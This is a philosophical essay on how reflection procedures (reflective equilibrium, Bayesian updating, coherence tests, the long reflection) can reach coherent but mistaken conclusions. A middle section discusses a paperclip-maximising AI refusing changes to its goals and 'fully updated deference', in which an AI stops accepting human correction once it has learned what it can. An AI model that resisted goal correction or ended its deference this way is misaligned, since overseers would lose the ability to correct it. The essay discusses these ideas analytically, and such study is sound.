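# Coherent but mistaken: errors that a process of reflection cannot detect from within

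## Reflection procedures and what would make their results mistaken

A reflection procedure is any process in which a person, a group or a formal system revises its own beliefs or values by comparing them with one another and with new information. For example, someone who thinks that promises are binding, but also that she may break a particular promise, will sooner or later give up one of these beliefs or find a distinction that lets her keep both. Philosophers have studied such procedures mainly as ways of justifying moral and logical principles, and statisticians have studied the formal ones. Any such procedure can remove every conflict among a set of beliefs and still leave false ones, if the set began with errors that never caused a conflict.

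In an invented example, the nine members of a valley's council set out to write a charter stating whose interests the council must consider. Every autumn, labourers from beyond the mountains come for three months to bring in the harvest and live in camps. All nine grew up believing that the council need not consider the labourers' interests. They know how the labourers live, none of them profits from the arrangement, and none has ever heard anyone question this belief.

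The members already agree that the council must consider newborn children, bedridden villagers, and sailors from the valley who have been at sea for years, and that it need not consider harvest labourers. They start with these cases and look for a principle that fits them.

| | Newborn child | Bedridden villager | Sailor at sea | Harvest labourer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The members' own judgment | counts | counts | counts | does not count |
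| Principle: whoever works in the valley | does not count | does not count | does not count | counts |
| Principle: whoever the council's decisions can harm | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Principle: whoever belongs to a valley household | counts | counts | counts | does not count |

The work principle fails everywhere. The harm principle fails only for the labourers, so the members conclude that it is too broad. They adopt the household principle and spend several more years on hard cases, such as foster children and widows who have moved away, until no judgment conflicts with any principle. The council hears petitions only from people whose interests count, so no labourer ever gives the members a reason to reconsider.

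The shared judgment about the labourers survived this process and also determined which principle was chosen. Without the last column of the table, the harm principle and the household principle would have fitted the cases equally well. The household principle now explains the labourers' exclusion, which is itself part of the evidence for that principle.

The members' starting point is the set of judgments, standards of evidence and rules of revision they began with, including the rule about petitions. Their final view is coherent, meaning that its parts are consistent and support one another. If the exclusion is wrong, the charter is a coherent but mistaken outcome, one that passes the council's own tests but is still wrong. Those tests are internal checks, since they use only material the members already have, including any observations they have taken in.

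### Reflective equilibrium

The council followed a method that philosophers call reflective equilibrium, though it didn't know the name. Nelson Goodman described the core of the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what could justify a rule of inference. He answered that people justify rules by their agreement with the particular inferences they accept, and justify those inferences by their agreement with the rules. Deriving a rule from a deeper one isn't enough, because the deeper rule needs justifying too. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they won't accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. For example, a gambler who has seen five heads in a row may infer that tails is due. If he also accepts that earlier tosses of a coin have no effect on later ones, he has to give up one of the two, usually the inference. Goodman acknowledged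 that this kind of justification is circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His version became the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Roughly, a person begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also let her discard judgments she makes with hesitation. The council's judgment about the labourers passes all of these filters. But if one member once saw a sick child in the camp and felt, briefly and uncertainly, that the child's interests should matter, the filter for confidence lets him discard that doubt before the reflection starts.

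Next she looks for general principles that account for her judgments and apply to cases she has not considered. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either one. Rawls described even firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, as only "provisional fixed points". She keeps revising until her principles and judgments agree, and that agreement is the equilibrium.

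How far she can move from her initial judgments depends on how widely she looks. In a narrow reflective equilibrium, she fits principles to those judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, favoured a wide equilibrium, in which she ideally considers every principle to which her judgments might plausibly conform, the arguments for and against each, and the relevant background theories from psychology, economics and elsewhere. Daniels added that a background theory should rest on judgments other than those that already support the principle. Suppose the council's members defend the household principle with a theory that people owe consideration only to those who share their hearth, but their only ground for this theory is that labourers have no claim on them. The theory then gives the principle no additional support.

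Wide reflective equilibrium permits the members to abandon the exclusion. Rawls was clear that a person's sense of justice might change radically during the process. But the method does not require them to abandon the exclusion as long as they find it more convincing than every principle that conflicts with it, which is why critics such as Richard Brandt have asked what makes the initial judgments credible. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, concedes in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes that someone may search for equilibrium conscientiously, with good information, and still lack justification for accepting the resulting principles.

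### Bayes' rule

Beliefs also come in degrees, and the standard method for revising degrees of belief is Bayes' rule. It calculates the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence from the hypothesis's probability before the evidence and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

Suppose the valley's doctor thinks it 20 percent likely that a certain well is unsafe. She has a test that comes out positive for 90 percent of unsafe wells and for 10 percent of safe ones. Imagine 1,000 wells like this one. Of the 200 unsafe wells, 180 test positive; of the 800 safe wells, 80 do. That makes 260 positive results, of which 180 come from unsafe wells, so a positive result should raise her probability from 20 percent to about 69 percent. With H for "the well is unsafe" and E for "the test is positive", the calculation is:

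P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

= (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The probability before the evidence, which statisticians call the prior, is an input to the rule. A colleague who began at 1 percent and saw the same positive result would reach about 8 percent, and his arithmetic would be as correct as hers. A third doctor who began at exactly zero would stay there after any number of positive results, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. His position on the well is much like the council's on the labourers.

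### The long reflection

The stakes of reflection are higher when the people reflecting will go on to do something irreversible, unlike writing a charter, which a later council can rewrite. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill had such situations in mind when they proposed what they call the long reflection. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) presents an early version in MacAskill's words. Humanity first reduces its risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then, before it settles other star systems or builds civilization in one particular way, it spends tens of thousands of years working out what is of value, with perhaps 10 billion people taking part in the debate. MacAskill argues that 10,000 years is a short delay because humanity may exist for billions of years.

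Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) places the long reflection after humanity has reached a lasting state of low existential risk and before it fulfils its potential. Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, which opposes the proposal, quotes its central requirement that people be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might fix much of the future. Ord's examples of such steps include genetic changes to human biology. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* records estimates of how long the process would take, with "centuries (or more)" from Ord and perhaps a million years from MacAskill.

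The case for going slowly rests largely on past moral errors. Wiblin and Harris point out that Kant argued early for universal democracy but also ranked races by moral worth. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces MacAskill's remarks that Aristotle was extraordinarily intelligent and morally committed, yet defended slavery as a precondition for some people to have good lives. Aristotle is a historical counterpart of the council, but the match is inexact. He knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery contrary to nature, and he argued against them in the *Politics*, whereas the council's members never met the objection. Such errors presumably continue today. *The Long Reflection* (Ord, 2020), an extract from Ord's book, counts the treatment of billions of animals in the modern meat industry among present injustices.

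MacAskill explains such errors by morality's lack of empirical feedback. A falling bridge shows an engineer that a theory is wrong, but a person with a wrong moral theory can discover the mistake only through more moral reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, adds a point that applies directly to the labourers. Societies gave up many forms of discrimination because the people who suffered under them argued, protested and went on strike. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this, so on questions about them, the losing side will not create a conflict that reflection would have to resolve.

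MacAskill wants a long reflection to leave as much open as possible, including the choice of moral method. That would help against some errors like the council's, but people would still have to decide when to stop. Ord accepts that complete certainty and consensus in ethics may be out of reach. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggests that humanity could at least work out how much of either is enough. But people would work this out using the same judgments whose soundness is in doubt. The council's members were confident enough by any standard they would have set themselves. MacAskill has since come to treat the long reflection as one option among several. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents it as one possible form of a society that is on course for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is.

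### What "mistaken" can mean

The word "error" has a clear meaning for factual questions, because the well is either safe or unsafe, whatever probability the doctor gives. For questions of value, whether the council made an error depends on what, if anything, makes a moral view correct.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone concludes. If the labourers' interests do count, the council is wrong, and it would still be wrong if all of humanity agreed with it after a million years of faultless reasoning. Realism therefore allows for every kind of coherent error, including errors that all the available starting points share. A realist can treat reflective equilibrium as evidence of moral truth, as David Brink does, but that evidence can mislead. In another passage that MichaelA collected, MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time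 would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and says that a failure to converge would make him doubt that there is. Inferring correctness from convergence is much less safe, because people can converge as a result of beginning in the same place, as the nine members did. Forethought makes a similar point about the spread of liberal values over recent centuries, which will naturally look like progress to people whose values came out of that history.

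Other philosophers hold that the correct answer is whatever an ideal version of the procedure would yield. On this view, the council can err only if its members fell short of that ideal because they lacked information, reasoned badly, considered too few principles or stopped too early. Whether they fell short depends on what the ideal requires. If it requires a hearing for everyone a decision affects, and the members would have dropped the exclusion after listening to the labourers, then the charter is mistaken, although those who wrote it had no sign of the mistake. If the ideal instead keeps the members' own judgments and adds only full information and sound logic, and the exclusion survives, then the exclusion is correct, at least for them.

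Specifying a reflection procedure requires many choices. Forethought lists how to resolve conflicts among preferences, how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the process may lead people from where they began. The essay argues that treating one way of making these choices as objectively right conflicts with the usual motive for grounding morality in reflection, which is suspicion of objective moral standards. This objection has less force against someone who never had that suspicion.

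The last possibility is that there is no correct answer beyond what each agent endorses. On this view, the members are not mistaken about the exclusion, because they endorse it. A labourer who rejects the charter wants something different, and neither side has missed a truth. This view still allows errors of fact and of reasoning about means. If the members had excluded the labourers only because they believed the labourers' home valleys compensated them for every injury, when no valley did, the exclusion would fail by the members' own values. False factual beliefs can produce a coherent error on any of the three views. The council had no such belief about the labourers, so whether it erred depends on which view of moral correctness is right.

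## Sorting errors by whether the procedure can notice them

Suppose the council's exclusion of the labourers is an error. Whether the members could discover this themselves depends on what they check. To test whether a procedure can detect an error, imagine running it twice, once with the error and once without, and compare the results of all its checks, such as whether beliefs contradict each other and whether predictions come true. If any result differs between the two runs, the procedure has a chance of detecting the error. If none differs, more reflection with the same checks will not reveal it.

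| Kind of error | Example | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A clerk puts the flood before the wedding, the wedding before the fire, and the fire before the flood | The three claims cannot all be true |
| Failed prediction | A miller expects the stream to freeze by midwinter, and it keeps running | The forecast and the observation disagree |
| Scatter | A surveyor measures a mineshaft three times and gets 47, 52 and 58 metres | At least two of the readings are wrong |
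| Shared bias | The first ten metres of the surveyor's rope are missing, so every reading is ten metres too high | Nothing |
| Missing consideration | A committee chooses a site for a bridge and never asks how high the river rises in spring | Nothing, until the river rises |
| Faulty standard | A teacher marks an exam with an answer key that contains a mistake, and the pupils learned from the same key | Nothing |

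Someone can notice an error without being able to locate it. The clerk knows that one of his three claims is false but not which one. An error can also become noticeable when someone adds a check. The surveyor would discover the missing ten metres if he borrowed a second rope, and anyone who compares the wrong river model's forecasts with the water level will eventually see the error.

### Shared bias

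*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, uses a shooting arcade to explain the difference between scatter and bias. Five friends share a rifle and fire one shot each. If the sight is bent, their shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. Someone who sees only the back of the target, which has no bull's-eye, can tell at once how widely the shots scatter but not whether they are off centre.

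Scatter can therefore be measured even when nobody knows the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of US asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Random assignment gives judges broadly similar cases, so at least one of the two must have been far from the right rate, whatever that rate was. If every judge had admitted 5 percent, the comparison would have revealed no problem, even if 5 percent was badly wrong.

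A simple model makes this exact. Each judgment y is the sum of the truth θ, a bias b that all the judgments share, and a random error e that differs from one judgment to the next:

y = θ + b + e

Suppose the mineshaft is 50 metres deep (θ = 50), the rope adds ten metres to each reading (b = 10), and the random errors have a standard deviation of 4 metres. If the surveyor takes 100 readings, their average will be close to 60 metres. Because the random errors partly cancel out, the average has a standard deviation of only 4/√100 = 0.4 metres, and the usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 × 0.4, or about 0.8 metres, on either side of it. The surveyor therefore reports a depth of about 60 metres, give or take 0.8, which is about ten metres too deep.

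Taking more readings makes him surer of the wrong number. With 10,000 readings, the interval shrinks to about 0.08 metres on either side of his average. The expected squared error of his average is b² plus the variance of the average. For 100 readings, that is 100 + 0.16, and further readings can reduce only the 0.16.

He can't find the bias by comparing his readings with each other either. The difference between any two of them is

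y₁ − y₂ = (θ + b + e₁) − (θ + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

and b has cancelled out. The same happens in every check that depends only on differences, such as measuring the spread, looking for outliers, or comparing the morning's readings with the afternoon's. A shaft 60 metres deep and an undamaged rope (θ = 60, b = 0) would produce readings with exactly the same distribution. The sum θ + b is identifiable, meaning that the data could in principle determine it, but θ alone is not.

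A bias becomes noticeable when only some of the judgments have it. If the surveyor takes 50 readings with the damaged rope and 50 with a sound one, the two averages will differ by about ten metres. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 metres, so he can be sure that something is wrong with at least one rope, though he still needs another reason to decide which. The council's members never had judgments without the bias to compare with their own, because all nine had grown up with the same belief about the labourers.

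*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a more general result for any procedure that chooses an action from a record of past observations. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record, but the right action is A in the first and B in the second. Because the procedure uses only the record, it chooses A with the same probability q in both worlds. It is therefore right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second. These probabilities can't both be more than one half, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure errs at least half the time, however long the record becomes.

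The proof assumes that the procedure is limited to observation. It no longer applies if the procedure can include interventions, or if there are good grounds for ruling out one of the worlds. For example, the surveyor could lower his rope beside a tower of known height.

### Considerations that never arise or get lost

A consideration that nobody raises cannot conflict with anything in a process of reflection. The council's rule about petitions keeps the labourers' complaints from being raised when the council reflects.

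Reflection can also lose a consideration that it began with. Stuart Armstrong describes how in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when her morality no longer gives her any reason to change it. This stopping rule doesn't refer to her original intuitions, so she judges her final morality only by its own standards. Armstrong imagines someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom, which are difficult to balance. If she discards one of them, the rest of her values become much easier to reconcile, and the discarded value is unlikely to come back because nothing that remains requires it. Errors along the way therefore tend to end the process too early, in a state that lasts even though she reached it by mistake.

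If such losses are permanent, longer reflection makes them more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of revision has a 1 percent chance of discarding a particular value by mistake, and no later round restores it. The value has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 rounds, and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

One reader objected to Armstrong that discarding a value doesn't make a morality more consistent, because the result conflicts with the morality the person began with. This is reasonable if the person keeps a record of her original values, since she can compare her conclusions with it and notice that a value is missing. But she cannot learn from the comparison whether she should have given the value up. According to another comment, Westerners have largely stopped honouring their ancestors, although doing so is roughly consistent with their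 other values. It is burdensome, and the ancestors don't demand it. Someone could regard this change as a loss or as an improvement, and a list of earlier values would not settle which it is.

A check on complexity has a similar weakness. If reflection tends to go wrong by discarding values, a sudden simplification might be a warning sign, and Armstrong mentions having suggested something like this. But a reader pointed out that a morality also becomes simpler when one set of rules for everybody replaces separate rules for different races. The council's charter would become simpler too if the council stopped excluding the labourers, and the check would flag what may well be a correction.

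### A consistent theory that contains a falsehood

Logicians can prove that a consistent theory may be false because they define consistency exactly. A theory is consistent if its axioms do not imply both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It covers addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a given number, then it is true of every whole number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

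If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a theory with a false axiom but no contradiction. A contradiction would mean that the original axioms refute the new one, and so prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that they cannot prove this.

The false axiom causes no contradiction because no single proof can use all the results that together conflict with it. Logicians assign a number to every possible proof, so the axiom amounts to the claim that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction. For any particular number, the enlarged theory can prove that this number does not encode one. These infinitely many results conflict with the axiom only when taken together, and a proof has finitely many steps.

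*The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) draws the further consequence that the enlarged theory proves itself inconsistent, which is false. Its one added axiom states that a contradiction can be proved in Peano arithmetic, and any such proof is also a proof in the enlarged theory, which contains all the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Adding the true statement that the enlarged theory is consistent therefore produces a contradiction, while adding the false statement that it is inconsistent does not. Because of the error in the starting theory, a person who chose between these two statements by consistency alone would choose the false one.

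The enlarged theory fails a stricter test called 1-consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if, roughly, it never proves that some number has a simple checkable property while also proving of each individual number that it lacks the property. However, other false theories pass this test, and nobody can apply it by inspecting proofs one at a time, because there are infinitely many proofs.

This example is a limited guide to human reflection. Gödel's theorem concerns what can be derived within one formal system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that people may still be able to establish the system's consistency by some other conclusive argument. Attempts to apply the theorem outside mathematics are controversial. The only lesson that carries over to reflection is that consistency does not guarantee truth.

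### Properties an agent would choose to keep

A person can sometimes revise her standards as well as the beliefs she tests with them, but this doesn't help if she has to judge a standard by that same standard. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses this problem for an AI that can rewrite itself. The term refers to a way in which such AIs could differ even though each would choose to stay as it is.

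Yudkowsky's main example is goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would foresee the killings and doesn't want them. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about human welfare, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Both agents have reflected correctly. Yudkowsky contrasts this with flaws such as being unable to understand general relativity or to beat a human at poker. Unlike the desire for paperclips, these flaws tend to disappear as an agent becomes more capable, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to repair them.

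Priors behave in the same way. The doctor thinks it 20 percent likely that the well is unsafe, and her colleague thinks it 1 percent likely. Suppose each compares the two figures by their expected penalty, where the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the result (1 for an unsafe well, 0 for a safe one). By her own probabilities, the doctor expects a penalty of 0.16 if she uses 20 percent and about 0.196 if she uses 1 percent. Her colleague expects about 0.01 from his own figure and 0.046 from hers. Each concludes that the other should change. Test results would bring their estimates closer together, but until some come in, neither has an internal reason to change.

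Yudkowsky adds decision theories, the rules an agent uses to make choices based on its beliefs and goals. One family of rules evaluates each act by what it causes, while another chooses the policy that would have looked best before any evidence came in. He thinks agents of both kinds could settle into designs they would see no reason to abandon, although the two kinds would act differently in some situations. If so, an agent with a bad decision theory will not necessarily replace it as its other abilities improve.

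Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, agreed in a reply on the same page that such properties do not correct themselves, but he saw two ways to get them right. Designers could work out the correct settings in advance, or they could build a system that defers to human judgment and adopts the prior or decision theory that people would endorse on reflection. He thought deference was much more promising, because designers will need the techniques for it anyway to get the system's values right. He also doubted that a provisional prior or decision theory would cause a disaster in the meantime.

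Christiano's proposal gives the system a reason to change a setting it would otherwise keep, but it doesn't establish whether the people the system defers to are right. If their reflection starts from a shared bias, the system will adopt that bias, and its agreement with them won't be evidence that either is unbiased. The system also has to work out what people would endorse, and *Fully updated deference* describes how this could end its deference. A system that is uncertain about its goal may let people correct it because they know something about that goal that it doesn't. But it may do better, by its own standards, to learn the goal by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, even if it misinterpreted what it observed.

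### Separating a person's values from her biases

How well such a system could learn depends on how much it can infer about values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can infer almost nothing about a person's values from behaviour alone without making assumptions about how rational the person is.

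They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming he already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This complete description of her behaviour is her policy, π. He explains it with two components. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. A planner p turns her values into behaviour, and includes all her biases and limitations. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, meaning that this planner with these values produces the observed behaviour.

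For any values R, some planner produces π. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever values it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. The observer can therefore attribute any values to the person and explain any difference between those values and her behavior as irrationality.

A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about this result, discusses people who drink coffee and avoid heroin. All the explanations below perfectly fit the behaviour of a woman who drinks coffee every morning and always refuses heroin.

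| What she values | How her values lead to her behaviour | What a helper who believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, and staying off heroin | She chooses what she values | Bring her coffee |
| Staying off both | Dependence makes her drink coffee anyway | Help her give up coffee |
| Both coffee and heroin | Mistaken fear keeps her from heroin | Give her heroin |
| Staying off coffee, and taking heroin | She always chooses what she values least | Take away her coffee and give her heroin |
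| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she valued | Anything |

Bayes' rule cannot help the observer distinguish between these five hypotheses. Evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, and everything she does is equally likely under all five. His odds among them will therefore stay the same.

Scientists face the same difficulty with any theory and usually deal with it by preferring the simplest explanation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against the angels, but physicists can ignore them because they add complexity and because believing in them wouldn't change any predictions. The five explanations of the woman's behaviour also make the same predictions,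 but a helper who acts on the wrong one could kill her.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and a short extra step computes the person's policy from them, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a short extra step also leads from the policy to some absurd explanations, such as that the person values nothing or values exactly what she does, so these are about as simple as any explanation that fits.

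Reversing an explanation adds almost nothing to its complexity either. Let −p be the planner that treats every set of values as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so if the correct explanation fits, so does one in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants and goes wrong every time. The proof assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.

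They also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. This is disputable, because the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour may work by applying her actual biases to her actual values. A search for simple explanations would then find the correct one on the way to the absurd ones. But the reversed explanation would still be almost exactly as simple as the correct one.

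Assuming that people are rational removes most, but not all, of this freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even if the observer knows the rule by which someone turns values into choices, many reward functions produce identical behaviour, so no estimation method can distinguish them using that behaviour alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that watching people in altered environments may identify what they want, and that some predictions about new situations are reliable even when their preferences remain partly unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is harder than this one, because an observer who has assumed nothing about rationality can combine any values with a biased planner that fits the person's behaviour in every environment he tries.

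He has to assume something, and researchers have begun to work out which assumptions are enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) assumes that the person is still learning to act well and that her choices improve over time in a specified way. It proves that some methods can then recover information about her preferences, and that in other cases no method can guarantee it. Asking her helps only if he assumes that she knows what she wants and reports it truthfully, because her answers are part of her behaviour too.

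People attribute values and mistakes to each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. Someone judging which of her past choices expressed her values and which were lapses relies on the same kind of assumption. If her assumption is mistaken and everyone she consults shares it, they will confirm her answer.

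## Testing a body of beliefs for coherence

The most readily available internal check is to see whether the beliefs at the end of a reflection fit together. It requires no answer key or new observations, which is also why researchers try consistency tests on language models.

Testing beliefs for coherence involves more than checking for contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs are consistent but don't cohere, because none of them is a reason to believe the others. The beliefs that Moe is wincing, that he is squealing, that he is yelling "that hurts" and that he is in pain do cohere, because his pain would explain the rest, even though none of these beliefs logically implies another.

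Laurence BonJour gave a fuller list of criteria in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reproduces. A coherent system contains no contradictions, and it does not combine a belief with the belief that the first is very improbable. Its coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferences that connect its beliefs, and decreases if the system splits into largely unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies.

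The council's charter does well by all these criteria. The labourers' exclusion would have been an anomaly under the harm principle, but the household principle explains it.

The criteria do not combine into a single score. One system may have more connections and another fewer anomalies, and BonJour gave no rule for weighing these against each other. Counting connections also favours large systems, since going from 10 beliefs to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

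According to coherentism, which BonJour then defended, passing the test justifies the beliefs. If a belief rests on reasons, those reasons seem to need reasons of their own. Foundationalists think the chain ends in beliefs that need no support from others. Coherentists think that beliefs can support each other, like the bricks in an arch, and that a person's reasons justify a whole system of beliefs before they justify any single one. Most epistemologists reject coherentism, but the Internet Encyclopedia notes that many moral philosophers accept it, under the influence of Rawls.

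Modern coherentists generally accept that a belief about a well is true only if the well is as the belief describes it, however well the belief fits with other beliefs. They therefore need an argument that coherent beliefs are likely to match the facts.

### Consistent fairy tales

In the 1930s, two members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, disagreed about whether a body of beliefs has to meet any test besides coherence. Otto Neurath treated records of observations as sentences of the form "N. N. observed such and such at this time and place". He held that scientists may discard such a record, like any other sentence, if it conflicts with the rest of what they accept. Moritz Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, agreed that the records can be wrong, because observers hallucinate and printers make mistakes. But he thought that if any statement may be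 discarded when it conflicts with the others, the only criterion of truth left is whether statements agree with one another. In his view, a fairy tale without contradictions would then be as true as a chemistry textbook.

The author could avoid conflicts with known facts by setting the tale on a distant star. Schlick added that even this is unnecessary, because the author could just as well demand that everyone else revise their beliefs to fit the tale.

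Philosophers now distinguish two objections in this complaint. According to the isolation objection, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs can be coherent without any contact with the world. *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout for a philosophy course, imagines a man called Magic Feldman who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. His beliefs are coherent if Johnson's are, but he believes he is running down a court while he sits at a desk reading.

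According to the alternative-systems objection, many incompatible systems are equally coherent, so coherence cannot tell anyone which of them to believe. The clerk with the contradictory dates for the flood, the wedding and the fire can remove the contradiction by dropping any one of his three claims:

| Claim he drops | Chronicle that remains |
|---|---|
| The fire came before the flood | Flood, wedding, fire |
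| The flood came before the wedding | Wedding, fire, flood |
| The wedding came before the fire | Fire, flood, wedding |

All three chronicles are consistent, and at most one of them is true.

Schlick considered choosing between systems by keeping the statements that require the least revision elsewhere, but objected that the result depends on which statements one counts. If jokes and lies are included, they have as much influence as careful reports, so one first has to ask where each statement came from. In the council's case, the rule would favour the household principle because it requires no revisions, regardless of where the judgment about the labourers came from.

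The standard coherentist reply to the alternative-systems objection, which *Lecture 17* also gives, is that two people with radically different systems of belief may each be justified in believing what fits their own, just as two juries may reasonably reach different verdicts after hearing different evidence. This is a plausible account of who is reasonable, but it does not help someone decide whether a particular result is true, because it allows that a reasonable person's result may be false.

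### BonJour's answer and his retraction

BonJour accepted that beliefs about the world need input from the world, and he tried to provide it within coherentism. He began with what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which occur to a person without her inferring or choosing them. For example, someone glances at her desk and finds herself believing that a red book is lying on it. She also believes that this belief arose spontaneously, that it is visual, and that spontaneous visual beliefs are usually true in good light. These further beliefs support her belief about the book. BonJour's Observation Requirement is that a system of beliefs about the world must include the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are very likely to be true.

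Under this requirement, a person who relies on her eyes keeps acquiring beliefs she did not choose, and any of them might conflict with the rest of her system. The author of a finished fairy tale does not face this risk, because nothing new has to fit into the story. BonJour argued that if the person's system nevertheless stays coherent and stable for a long time, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

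Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, reviews the explanations that BonJour rejected. Chance might produce a run of observations that all fit together, but a long one is very improbable. A deceiving demon could produce any observations, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it wanted exactly these. BonJour also considered the possibility that the world causes a person's spontaneous beliefs but gives her a distorted picture. He thought such a picture was unlikely to remain stable.

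Distorted pictures are the hardest case for BonJour. The surveyor with the damaged rope does not choose his readings, and they will agree with each other as long as he uses that rope. BonJour could answer that the surveyor has other sources of information, and that one day a miner will lower a 55-metre ladder and find that it reaches the bottom. This is a good answer for mineshafts, but it depends on inputs that do not share the bias. Hauptli reports an objection by Marshall Swain, who cited the belief systems of religious believers and of people without scientific training as apparent examples of skewed pictures. A member of the valley's council who walks past the labourers' camp may spontaneously believe that everything there is as it should be. He could react the same way every autumn for fifty years, and his reaction would always fit the charter.

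BonJour later withdrew his answer for a more basic reason, conceding in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997) that the alternative-systems objection "recurs all over again". His theory required a system to contain spontaneous beliefs, but a coherentist can establish that a belief is spontaneous only by pointing to other beliefs in the same system. Schlick's storyteller can supply those too, by adding a narrator who has unbidden visions and a statement that such visions are nearly always accurate. The story then satisfies the Observation Requirement as well as any system of sincere beliefs does.

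In 1985, BonJour had tried to exclude such inventions by requiring that someone actually hold the beliefs and live by them. He argued that an invented system would soon become incoherent, because the observations it called for would not occur. He later saw that this reply assumes that a person can tell directly which beliefs she has and how they arose. A coherentist can't assume this, since she has to justify her beliefs about her own mind by coherence as well. BonJour gave up pure coherentism, although he still thought coherence would be a major part of the correct theory.

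The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought his version of coherentism escaped the isolation objection. In *Reply to Bonjour* (1979), he explains that by "coherent" he means coherent with the plausible data. This excludes the fairy tale only if someone can tell which data are plausible without relying on the tale.

The concession matters for anyone who reviews someone else's reflection. If the reviewer receives only the final beliefs, and one of them is that the beliefs rest on observation, she has to check that belief like any other. She learns more if she sees the observations being made or knows independently how the other person obtained them.

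### When agreement is evidence

Although a coherent system can be false, agreement is often good evidence. C. I. Lewis explained why in 1946 with the example of several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. There are many false stories a mistaken witness could tell, so two such witnesses will rarely tell the same one. If their stories match, they are most likely true.

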